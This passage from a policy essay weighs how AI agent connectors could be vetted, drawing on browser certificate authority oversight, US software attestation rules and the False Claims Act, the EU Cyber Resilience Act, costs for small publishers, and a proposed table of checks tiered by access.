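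Premise 5 partly holds because of these programmes. Google, Microsoft and Salesforce hold a large share of the mail, files and customer records that companies want their agents to use. But a shop that keeps customer records in its own database issues its own access tokens, so no outside company can set conditions. Nor can any of the three see what else the agent is connected to. Google can require the inbox connector's publisher to pass a test, but it can't stop the shop from connecting the same agent to a private database.

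### How browsers police certificate authorities

The web is an open system that has had a similar problem for decades. Anyone can set up a website, so browsers need a way to check that a site presented as a bank's really belongs to the bank. They use certificates, which are signed statements that a particular key belongs to a particular web address. Companies and non-profits called certificate authorities issue them, and each browser maker keeps a list of the authorities it trusts. To stay on the list, an authority must follow common rules and pass an outside audit every year.

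Audits alone were not enough. DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, had passed its audits when an intruder used its systems in 2011 to issue hundreds of false certificates. Someone used one of them, for Google's addresses, to spy on Gmail users in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but did not tell the public. The public learned of it at the end of August, after a user in Iran asked on a Google forum why Chrome was showing a warning. Chrome showed the warning because it had a built-in list of the authorities that Google used. Most other websites had no such protection.

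Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs where anyone can add certificates but nobody can delete them. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack proof of logging. As a result, an authority can no longer issue a usable certificate in secret, and the owner of a web address can check the logs for certificates it never requested.

In 2015 the logs helped Google discover that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec investigated and reported 23 improper test certificates. Google searched the logs and found more within minutes. Symantec looked again and counted another 164 for existing addresses and 2,458 for addresses that nobody had registered. Its auditors had not stopped this. In 2017 the browser makers announced that they would gradually withdraw trust from Symantec's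 certificates.

In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would reject new certificates from Entrust, another large authority, starting that autumn. Entrust had issued certificates that broke the rules, been slow to revoke them and repeatedly promised improvements it did not make. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, followed Google's decision. Existing certificates kept working until they expired, so Entrust's customers had time to buy new ones elsewhere.

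Host makers could learn two things from this history. The first is that they could penalize assessors instead of individual connectors. Browser makers audit a limited number of authorities rather than hundreds of millions of websites, and when they drop an authority, its customers can move to another. Host makers could keep a list of approved assessors and drop any whose reports turn out to be false. The connectors a dropped assessor had reviewed would stay online while their publishers found a new one.

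The second is to let outsiders check. Hosts could refuse any tool definition that isn't in a public log. Postmark could then have searched the log for connectors using its name, and researchers could have compared each version with the last. If attestations were logged as well, with the assessor's name and date, anyone could see which assessors' clients kept having breaches. Siddique's project plans to put its gateway records in such a log.

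The analogy has two limits. First, a false certificate is itself the error, so anyone can find it in the log. A log of tools would similarly be good at exposing impostors and altered descriptions, but it would not show that a publisher lets staff log in without a second factor or has changed the code on its server, so an assessor would still have to check for problems like these. Second, browser makers could require logging because a few companies make nearly all browsers. The leading AI hosts may be similarly few, but any programmer can build another, and many companies build their own.

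### What the law adds

Governments can require attestation from participants that no platform controls, at least if those participants sell something. American federal policy on software attestation has swung back and forth. After intruders got into government networks through an update to SolarWinds' network software in 2020, the White House decided that agencies should buy software only from producers that attested to secure development. The cybersecurity agency CISA published a common form in March 2024. The form required the chief executive, or someone else with authority to bind the company, to attest to practices such as separating build environments, using multi-factor authentication and checking for known vulnerabilities.

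In January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget withdrew the government-wide requirement, which it considered burdensome and more about paperwork than security. Each agency now decides whether to ask for the form. A connector scheme that relied on this form would have lost its legal basis in less than two years. Even at its strictest, the rule did not cover open-source software that agencies obtained directly and for free, so it would have excluded most volunteers' connectors.

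The False Claims Act has been more durable. It lets the US government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment, and it rewards insiders who report them. In March 2025 the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million. It had reported a score of 104 out of 110 for its compliance with NIST SP 800-171. A consultant later found that the true score was minus 142, and the company did not correct the figure until almost a year later, after investigators had subpoenaed it. In July 2025 the DNA-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold agencies systems with security weaknesses while claiming that they met security standards. The Justice Department maintained that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into the systems.

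These cases show that a signed statement can have serious consequences even without a security breach. Both depended on whistleblowers inside the company alerting the government, and a two-person publisher has few potential whistleblowers. The act protects only the government's money, so if a publisher gave the online shop a false attestation, the shop would have to sue for breach of contract or a consumer protection agency would have to act.

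The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will apply more widely. Its reporting duties are already in force, and its main requirements are due to apply from 11 December 2027. Makers of software sold in the EU will have to assess its risks, deliver it without known exploitable flaws and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. For most products, the maker may assess its own compliance, then sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE mark. Products that the law lists as important or critical face stricter procedures, which in some cases require an outside assessor.

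This is self-attestation, but authorities can demand the technical file, order a product off the market and impose fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover for breaking the main requirements. If authorities rarely ask for the file, the declarations may be no more accurate than the unchecked ones in other fields.

The act covers only some connectors. It applies to a company that sells a connector for customers to install, but not to a volunteer who publishes one for free with no commercial activity. Organisations that support open-source projects have lighter duties. A connector that runs only on its publisher's servers is generally a service, which the act covers only where it is a necessary part of a product. The publishers of two connectors with the same tools and the same access to the shop's data could therefore have different legal duties.

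### Costs for volunteers and small publishers

A fee of $540 a year is small compared with the damage from a theft like Drift's, but every publisher pays the same amount, however few users it has. A publisher with 300,000 users pays less than a fifth of a cent per user, while one with 300 users pays $1.80 per user and may earn nothing from any of them. D'Mello had retired some applications by January 2025 because paying about $500 a year for each no longer made sense. Another developer in the same discussion seemed to have ended two or three projects for the same reason.

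Some of these losses may be worth accepting. A developer who can't afford a $540 check for an application that can read a whole mailbox may not be able to afford prompt repairs either. But the fee can drive out careful applications with few users as well as neglected ones, and users may replace a lost application with something worse, such as an unlisted connector that nobody has checked.

If three platforms each required their own assessment at Google's price, a publisher would pay $1,620 a year to have the same code tested three times. The App Defense Alliance gives this duplication as a reason for a common standard.

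Rules can favour large firms even when there is no fee. Microsoft accepts an MCP server only from the owner of the service or a partner of the owner, and OpenAI rejects unofficial connectors. Both rules keep impostors out, but they also let the owner of a popular service decide whether a rival's agent, or a volunteer with a better design, can offer a connector to it. The companies that would set the requirements for connectors often publish connectors too. Siddique proposes a commercial authority to vouch for records of tool calls, but concedes that it would bring back some of the concentration of power that an open format is meant to avoid.

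Doing nothing also favours large firms. If users can't tell a careful unknown publisher from a careless one, the safe choice is a famous name. A cheap and credible attestation would help the unknown publisher compete, if every directory accepted it. Anthropic's published policy keeps its directory free to enter, and Microsoft pays, within limits, for a penetration test if a developer doesn't already have one each year. A levy on the largest hosts could similarly fund assessments for small publishers, with the added advantage that publishers would no longer pay their own assessors.

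### Duties that rise with access

The best way to limit these costs is to check connectors more thoroughly when they can do more harm. The App Defense Alliance's *Assurance Levels* offers a model. Every application has to meet the same requirements, and only the depth of checking differs. The platform chooses the level based on the sensitivity of the data, the number of users and signs of risk, so a careless developer can't pick the easiest check.

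For connectors, the levels might look like this:

| What the connector can do | What the publisher must provide | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Read public information only | A verified identity | An automatic scan by the directory |
| Read one user's private data | A self-attestation with test results, labelled as unchecked | A program repeats the tests |
| Send messages, change records or read many people's data | An independent assessment | An assessor the publisher hasn't chosen, with random rechecks |
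| Store credentials for many organisations | The same, plus a penetration test and proof of how it protects the credentials | As above, with the results open to customers |

The boundaries in this proposed table would cause problems. A publisher might split one connector into several to stay below a limit, so the directory would have to add up everything the publisher offers. A volunteer whose connector became popular could suddenly face a bill, though a six-month grace period and help from the levy would make the bill easier to manage. User numbers should raise a connector's level but never lower it, because a connector with only three users may serve three hospitals.

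Under these rules, a developer who publishes a free connector that reads weather reports would only have to prove who they are. Drift would have fallen in the last row of the table, which requires the most scrutiny, because it stored tokens for hundreds of companies. Both of the shop's connectors would need an independent assessment, the inbox connector because it can send messages and the database connector because it can read every customer's record.

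Levels for single connectors don't cover the danger of using the two together, so the host would still have to check each new combination. It could also ask the shop's administrator to attest to the controls for that combination before allowing the first unsupervised session.
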